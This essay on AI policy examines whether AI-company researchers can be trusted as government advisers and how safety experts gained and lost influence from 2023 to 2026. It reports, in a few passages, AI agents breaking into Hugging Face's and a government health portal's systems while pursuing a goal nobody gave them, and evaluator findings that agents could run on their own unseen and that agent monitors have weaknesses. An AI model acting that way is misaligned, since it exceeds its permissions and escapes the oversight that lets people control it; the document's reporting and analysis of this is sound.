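*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the language of competition to argue against such a rush. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Schmidt, the former chair of NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a state close to building AI far more capable than people would alarm its rivals, who could sabotage the project with cyber-attacks or even bomb its data centres. They call the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, a goal that rival states could share.

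The threat of sabotage would restrain a government only if its rivals could see how far its AI project had advanced. Analysts could count missile sites in satellite photographs, but they cannot tell from a photograph of a data centre what the AI inside it can do.

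## Can researchers inside AI companies be trusted as expert advisers?

The people who know what an AI system can do mostly work for the company that trained it. They see unreleased models, training methods and internal incidents that outsiders do not. They also earn salaries from the company and often own shares in it. A government that wants the best-informed advice on AI therefore has to take some of it from people who stand to gain or lose from its decisions.

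### What the companies can see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a scientist who studied only released models would never have encountered it. Companies also know best how much AI is speeding up their own research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, a claim outsiders have few ways to check.

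Very few companies hold such evidence. The non-profit METR needed access to the most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, and got it from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the technology writer Alberto says he thinks only Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier. Outsiders also depend on these companies for computing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

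Company experts have many routes to governments. Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023. Others have joined official expert groups, as Jack Clark did at the OECD, or moved into government, as Christiano did. OpenAI head Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis have appeared with President Trump at the G7. In September 2026 leading AI executives signed a one-page White House accord with Trump that called for independent evaluation of AI but did not specify how it should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

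### How commercial interest can bias advice

A company can mislead a government without publishing anything false. Suppose it runs 20 tests for dangerous behaviour and 4 go badly. If it publishes only 10 of the results, one of them bad, a minister will infer a failure rate of 10 percent instead of 20. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic has this kind of discretion. He wrote that its reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, thinks this sentence is more important than the reports' length.

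Companies can also limit what outsiders publish. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the company's consent. OpenAI replied that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. The companies do have secrets to protect, and evaluators can be attacked. In August 2026 the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But one person who has dealt with the companies told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require information they consider a trade secret.

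Commercial interest may also affect which dangers seem manageable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and that stopping development would be neither feasible nor desirable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to improve the industry's standards. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may well be sincere, but that does not remove the bias. People who think AI cannot be built safely are unlikely to apply for a job building it, so a company can end up with advisers who sincerely share its assumption that it can.

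Rules that burden rivals are a third source of suspicion. Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A large company can afford the fixed cost of testing more easily than a small one. Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to exempt smaller firms. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that the exemption spares them the cost of compliance, according to Lawfare.

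Anthropic also did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and which compete with its paid ones. It warned instead about misuse and authoritarian governments, and asked for a crackdown on "distillation", the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Willison (2026) also quotes its reply that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's support for restrictions on chip sales to China. These measures would hurt Anthropic's competitors, but security analysts with no stake in Anthropic also recommend some of them, so the benefit to the company is weak evidence of its motive.

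A company's interests can also bias what it says about AI in opposite directions. Withholding bad results makes AI look safer than it is. But a company has reason to make AI look more dangerous if it wants strict rules for its rivals or wants investors to think its product is extraordinarily powerful. An official cannot correct for both biases by discounting everything the company says equally.

### Warnings from employees

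In June 2024 thirteen people, mostly current and former OpenAI employees, published the "Right to Warn" letter. According to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, they said that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns and that whistleblower protection was inadequate. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried the signers was legal. The letter criticised the companies that had employed them and had little obvious commercial benefit for them.

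Resigning can cost a researcher more. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up shares is good evidence that he believed his warning, and a reason to doubt the suspicion, which Alberto mentions, that his departure was part of an orchestrated campaign. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, since colleagues who had seen similar material stayed.

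"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of frontier labs published on 28 July 2026, drew far more signatures. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 and names among the signers Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs another AI company. That count exceeds the 2025 estimate for the whole AI safety field, so many signers probably worked on something other than safety.

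The signers asked for less than some headlines suggested. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement says that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) accurately describes the statement as a request for help preparing to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

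In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the aim and said that the world will need to pace AI if progress becomes fast enough "at some point in the future". Employees who signed a letter that their employer supported were probably taking little risk, although the anonymous signers may not have felt safe. The list of signers is better evidence that concern had spread within the companies than that the signers were willing to make sacrifices for restraint.

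### Amodei's change of mind

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued a shared goal that nobody gave them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

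His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

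How far this counts as speech against interest depends on who would slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a company that slowed alone would fall behind, but if all slowed together, each would keep roughly its present position. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company near the front therefore gives up much less by calling for a joint slowdown than by slowing down alone.

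### Sincere or strategic?

Alberto notes that observers have read the essay as everything from marketing before a share sale to a warning that does not go nearly far enough. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public offering. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Each reading fits the text, because a company that feared its technology and one that wanted to advertise its power could publish much the same essay.

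Acts that a merely strategic company would usually avoid can help an official judge whether a company is sincere. Suppose the official thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If a sincere company would sign a public statement 90 percent of the time and a strategic one 60 percent of the time, a signature raises the official's confidence that the company is sincere from 50 to only 60 percent. If a sincere company would give up a large contract for its beliefs 50 percent of the time and a strategic one 5 percent of the time, giving up the contract raises that confidence from 50 to about 91 percent.

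Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take the work. This suggests that Anthropic will act on some of its principles even when doing so hurts the company, though the dispute was about military uses and is little evidence about its forecasts of losing control. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, which Altman called the first breach he had felt "viscerally", but a company might also pause just to avoid another embarrassment.

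Consistency over time is another clue. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha points out that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and still does now that Anthropic leads. That counts against the idea that he discovered the danger only once rules would protect his position. However, this consistency supports his older case for regulation more than his call to slow down, which is new. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

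In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without fully meeting that commitment, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did contain thresholds for the fourth level, though not the detailed warning signs it had promised. Revising an early policy can be reasonable, but an official would have more reason to trust the new version if some revisions had made a profitable release harder.

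### Opening the companies to outsiders

Outside evaluators could reduce the need to judge anyone's motives. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's earlier arrangements with companies were informal. An investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 showed both the value and the limits of access that depends on a company's invitation. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI had decided which dates and questions they could examine, and their remit did not cover its response to the incident.

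OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They stood by their conclusions and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions. Even unpaid evaluators can depend on companies for future invitations, and the investigators admitted that fear of discouraging such invitations had influenced their judgement in drafting and redacting the report.

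Anthropic offered better terms in October 2026. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may publicly call them unjustified.

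| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls access | What outsiders may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | No fee from OpenAI, but free use of its models | OpenAI set the scope | Findings, after OpenAI redacted non-public information |
| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 | METR's funders; Anthropic provides equipment and offices | Anthropic, with three main exclusions | Findings without a veto, subject to narrow redactions that METR may dispute |
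| SecureBio at Anthropic, October 2026 | Terms not public | Anthropic, for a narrow review | Findings that Anthropic approves |

The third row concerns a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. Reuters had reported on 5 October that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its talks, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. That is a plausible reason for a trial period, but such a period also gives new evaluators an incentive to be agreeable until they earn the right to publish freely.

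Evaluators have tried to keep their funding separate from the companies. METR relies on foundations, other donors and some government money, and it refuses donations from frontier lab employees. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. AVERI, an auditing organisation that has examined Google DeepMind, refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry pool money to pay for audits on a larger scale. This would make auditors less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry for funding.

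Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have state authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Amodei's proposed legislation includes embedded evaluators, and a law could end their reliance on the company's invitation if it also took the choice of evaluator away from the company.

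More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Whistleblower laws can help where evaluators have no access, because employees already have it. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, even if the company has broken no other rule. But the law does not entitle them to publish trade secrets, and they may still find it hard to get another job in such a small industry.

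Outside evaluators with access to AI companies have already reported findings that the companies had little reason to advertise. METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people's knowledge. Its staff also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. These reports are good evidence that evaluators don't publish only what companies would like to hear, though they don't show what METR had to leave out.

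### Would they change their minds?

A researcher at a company could belong to an epistemic community, just as Haas allowed that experts in government posts could, though the company itself is closer to an interest group. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* treats the field's mix of universities, companies and governments as productive rather than as a sign of deception.

Amodei's reversal on slowing down partly meets Haas's test of changing one's view in response to contrary evidence. He named the evidence that changed his mind, and he moved towards restraint. But his new position still lets Anthropic build advanced AI, so it does not show what he would do if the evidence contradicted the company's whole strategy. The wording of his promise to stop does not specify any finding that would trigger it. DuPont gave up CFCs once the evidence was strong enough, but it had substitutes to sell. An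 AI company that stopped building powerful models might have little else to offer its investors.

Individual researchers can pass the test more easily, because they can dissent or leave while the company carries on. An official who consults them can ask what result would change their advice and whether they would be free to publish that result. For Anthropic, the most informative case would be if METR published evidence that a profitable model was unsafe, and Anthropic disagreed and had to decide whether to delay the release.

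## How did AI safety experts gain and lose access to governments after 2023?

Few governments consulted AI safety researchers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year they were advising ministers, testifying to Congress and helping to set up government laboratories. By February 2025 they had lost much of this access, at least in Washington. Access does not guarantee influence, since a scientist can meet a president without changing any policy. After an election, a government can also drop a policy but keep the office that carried it out.

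### Letters, summits and institutes

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Russell, but the leading companies did not pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no measures. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Scientists and companies could agree when neither had to make concessions, as they did again in Singapore two years later.

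The statement was harder to ignore than an academic's warning, because companies rarely say that their own product might kill everyone. But it only partly explains why experts gained access to governments. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the same three company heads six days earlier, and Altman and Marcus had already testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. Bengio, Russell and Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee in July. Congress passed no law to restrain the most powerful models after these hearings.

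Britain moved faster. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written about the dangers of a race to build very powerful AI, in charge of a £100 million taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed what became the *International AI Safety Report*.

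Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Much of it dealt with civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI, but one part used a Korean War-era law to make companies report on their most powerful models. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. This let officials learn more about *p*, the probability of an accident in the earlier illustration, but the order did not limit what companies could build or commit officials to restraint.

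At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. In its framework, each company would set its own limit on tolerable risk, and it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that limit. No government could punish a company for breaking these promises.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, judge the first two summits a success and credit them with giving safety teams inside the companies more influence. This is plausible, since an employee can more easily ask for a risk assessment once the chief executive has promised one to a head of government. But the 30 authors are not detached judges, since they include Bengio, employees of Google DeepMind and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI and later became director of the British institute.

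CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) records that Japan, Singapore and the EU followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes early in 2024. That November, technical experts from nine countries and the EU, but not China, prepared to meet in San Francisco as an international network. All the leading developers had promised to cooperate with the American institute on testing, and it had a consortium of more than 200 organisations, but no law authorised it. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that asked Congress to pass one before the end of the year, but Congress did not.

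### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety".

The summit's agenda had changed before he arrived. Before the summit, Velasco and colleagues described how the French organisers had added tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture. They warned that a wider agenda could draw the meetings into general disputes about technology and away from the most capable systems. They also thought later hosts might know less about advanced AI safety than the first ones. France had its own reasons for the change, and it made the plans largely while Biden was president, so American politics cannot explain them.

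The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, while China signed it. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security, an objection that was not obviously directed at safety. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The word "safety" had also disappeared from the summits' names by February 2026, when India hosted the next one, the "AI Impact Summit", in New Delhi.

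The renamed institutes kept much of their work on catastrophic risk, so the change affected researchers in that field less than it seemed to. The British government said its institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, but would continue to study cyber-attacks, biological weapons and similar dangers. Ethics researchers lost more from that decision than safety researchers did. The American institute's new mandate also kept tests for cyber and biological risks, and added assessments of rival countries' systems. The administration was less interested in using the institute to develop rules for American companies.

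### What outlasted the welcome

Institutions survived better than the American policy did, though in very different health.

| Gain | Kind | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, October 2023 | Binding policy | Revoked in January 2025 |
| UK institute, November 2023 | Institution | Renamed once; well funded; no legal power over companies |
| US institute, November 2023 | Institution | Renamed twice; $10 million a year; no permanent head |
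| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary policy | Still voluntary, but a basis for the EU code |
| Network of institutes, 2024 | Institution | Still meeting, without "safety" in its name |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary code tied to a binding law | In use |

The British institute has done best. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and has drawn skilled researchers into government for less pay than companies offer. Several other national institutes use its testing software, as do independent evaluators in the United States. Haas expected ideas to spread this way, through colleagues who share methods. But these methods are for testing models, and a government can adopt them without deciding what to do about a bad result.

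In the EU, experts' ideas came closest to having legal force. The AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of a code explaining how to meet those duties. The code appeared in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, including loss of control, and to set limits in advance. Velasco and colleagues had already noted that the code was building on promises companies had made at summits. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then demonstrate to the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

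The American institute kept its staff in government but lost much of its standing. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The institute also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

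### Why did Washington turn away?

Kalish (2025) argues in *Existential Risk* that great-power competition led governments to sideline the AI safety community. He compares the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 and argues that the community had many of the attributes of an epistemic community, but that its agenda conflicted with governments' ideas of power and technological dominance. If he is right, better research or a more united community would have made little difference.

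The change of president explains the American case better than competition with China does. Biden cut China off from advanced chips a year before he signed his order on AI, and in October 2024 he told security agencies both to protect the American lead and to work with the safety institute on testing, so he evidently thought the two aims were compatible. The rivalry continued into 2025, but the president changed. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology, and Trump did so as soon as he took office.

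Kalish mentions political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate as well as rivalry, but his cases stop in 2024, before Trump revoked the order. Rivalry explains the order's replacement, an action plan about winning a race, better than it explains the revocation.

Both explanations fit Britain less well. It is not a contender for dominance in AI, and its government changed in July 2024, when Labour won an election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. More than two years later there was still no such law. Ministers wanted investment and good relations with Washington, so American politics and the rivalry with China probably affected them indirectly. Yet they kept the institute and continued to fund it. Any explanation of why governments sidelined the safety community has to account for why one of America's closest allies still employed it.

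Kalish's account fits the EU worst. European leaders also worry about falling behind, and in July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission published the code a week later and kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, although it made concessions on other parts of the Act. The main difference from Washington was that European legislators had passed a statute in 2024, while Biden had relied on an executive order that his successor could cancel on his own.

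Experts' access to government did not rise and fall in China as it did elsewhere. China joined the declarations at Bletchley and Paris, and Chinese institutions formed their own counterpart to the safety institutes in the same month as Vance's speech. Kalish finds that the Chinese state supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts institutional roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first. Of these two priorities, only national security has much to do with competition, since the Communist Party would presumably want chatbots to follow its line even if the United States had no AI industry.

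Industry lobbying explains the form of many agreements better than it explains why safety experts lost access. Companies helped defeat California's SB 1047, and their commitments in Seoul were voluntary. But large companies wanted Congress to make the American AI safety institute permanent, and OpenAI asked for more funding for it in 2026. They had reason to support an agency that could test their products but not ban them. The administration neglected the institute despite their support.

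The safety community's lack of a shared policy aim may also have contributed to its loss of access. Its members agreed only on testing and research, which partly survived.

The remaining explanation is the absence of a visible disaster. This was true of every country, so it cannot explain why they behaved differently. It was also true in 2023, when governments were eager to listen. A chatbot's ability had startled ministers then, but the surprise wore off. Still, this explanation, unlike the others, implies that frightening events would bring the experts back.

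### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI companies' agents got into outside systems without permission. The companies disclosed some of these themselves, and Australia disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had reached files in a government health portal. OpenAI paused some of its training. The known damage was far smaller than the catastrophes safety researchers fear, but the events resembled their warnings closely enough to count as a shock in Haas's sense. Haas would expect leaders to seek expert advice after such a shock, though Cross would not assume that they would follow it.

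Company leaders were among the first to get a hearing. In September OpenAI and Anthropic warned the UN Security Council about increasingly powerful systems and urged governments to cooperate, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Bengio had addressed the council a year earlier, so this access was not limited to companies. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed Trump's accord at the White House.

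The accord is voluntary. Its signatories promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from breaking into others, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes. They settled some dates with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

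- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

Independent experts may well do the auditing, but they will work for the companies that hire them. The accord therefore creates demand for expertise without giving the government much more expertise of its own. Daws (2026) adds in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that officials may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself.

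Security officials took two of the four leading posts in the government's own response. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other three leaders are an undersecretary from the defence department, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump's list of groups for the force to consult, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), included consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but not scientists.

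They did get a commission soon afterwards. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", which is at least close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control. The force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. The president appoints the council's members, so the report will be a better test of scientific influence if it recommends something he has already rejected.

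Meanwhile, the government's own testers moved closer to the White House and became less independent. Their institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House to report to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while supporters hope for more attention and money. Both could be right, and outsiders could tell most easily by checking whether the institute starts publishing again.

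### A hearing in London

The British government responded to the same incidents and to a cyber-attack in late November that forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him about the growing risks, and he cited their letter to a committee of MPs the next day.

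The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's central judgement. AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said there was no reliable evidence that present safety methods would work on much more capable systems. Burnham included AISI's uncertainty when he repeated the judgement to the MPs.

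Burnham's stated view of the danger is easier to trace to experts than almost any other leader's since 2023, but it is less clear how far the experts changed his mind. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks it took the cyber-attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised", and the *Financial Times*, which says AI had seemed largely peripheral to him when he took office in July. But Burnham had promoted AISI at the United Nations in September, before either event, and he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. The attack, the companies and his own scientists all pushed him in the same direction within about a week.

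His next steps mostly concerned access and institutions. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* also cites £500 million in the latest budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but gives no separate figure for testing. He asked the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, but did not announce a law requiring them to do so.

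A parliamentary committee had called for the same thing less than two weeks earlier. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises its report. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to pause dangerous training or block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. AISI's scientists would then not have to police the companies whose cooperation they need. The arrangement would also avoid the mistake of 1958, when governments left seismologists to decide how much undetected nuclear testing was tolerable.

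AISI's dependence on goodwill had already limited its access that autumn. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had examined them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the National Cyber Director's office and reports that Anthropic had not given AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute still saw other leading models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The White House relented after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. By then the British had learned that their access required the consent of the US government as well as the companies.

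The incidents help to explain the restriction. Scientists want to study a model that can break into computer systems because it is dangerous, but security officials also regard it as a capability that other countries should not see first. The incidents therefore made expert testing more valuable and one government less willing to share the models to be tested. Haas's account of crises barely covers this conflict, because refrigerants did not have to be kept secret while scientists measured their effect on ozone.

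The US government thus turned mainly to company leaders and security officials, and the British government to its own scientists and company leaders. Independent scientists played a smaller role in both countries. The comparison suggests that governments in a hurry use the experts they already have. Because of Sunak's decision in 2023, Burnham had an institute with three years of results and about $80 million a year, whereas Trump had a small office without a permanent head. But Trump had also called warnings about AI a "hoax", so he might have ignored a larger institute's advice as well.

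## Why do policymakers discount AI safety experts?

President Trump has compared people who warn about AI with people who warned about climate change. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he posted that the climate "HOAX never worked out for them, and now they're on to the next one". Other critics object to AI safety experts' donors, evidence or social circle, or to the cost of their proposals. Some of these objections are good reasons to doubt a warning, but others would apply just as well if the warning were true.

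### What officials say they trust

No published survey seems to measure how far legislators or civil servants trust AI safety researchers compared with other AI experts. Existing surveys mostly measure how well informed officials feel and where they get information. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. They found that 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent felt adequately informed. The researchers asked about AI's likely effects and possible policies, but not whose advice officials would believe.

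*AI use surges among policymakers* (Axios, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta. In the survey, 27 percent said that AI itself informs their views on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. About the same share cited experts, and about the same share cited web searches, but the question covered experts on every subject, not just AI safety.

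Researchers emailed some American state legislators expert information about AI and others stories about its effects. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) concludes that the stories mattered as much as the expertise. However, opening an email shows interest rather than trust. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarises an older interview study of congressional staff, which did not concern AI. The study's main finding, given in that title, suggests that even trusted research may not change a decision.

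Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, mainly because they fear that AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. People who distrust AI scientists for that reason may well agree with AI safety researchers, so this result is a poor guide to the safety researchers' standing.

Without better surveys, the evidence for what moved officials is what they said and did, and when.

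### Donors

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's money and has close ties to effective altruism. It has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Many safety researchers depend on donors like this one because government agencies have funded little research on alignment. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another major donor until the company collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

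In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) recounts *Politico*'s finding that the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come directly from OpenAI. The law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, but many of *Politico*'s sources saw a conflict of interest.

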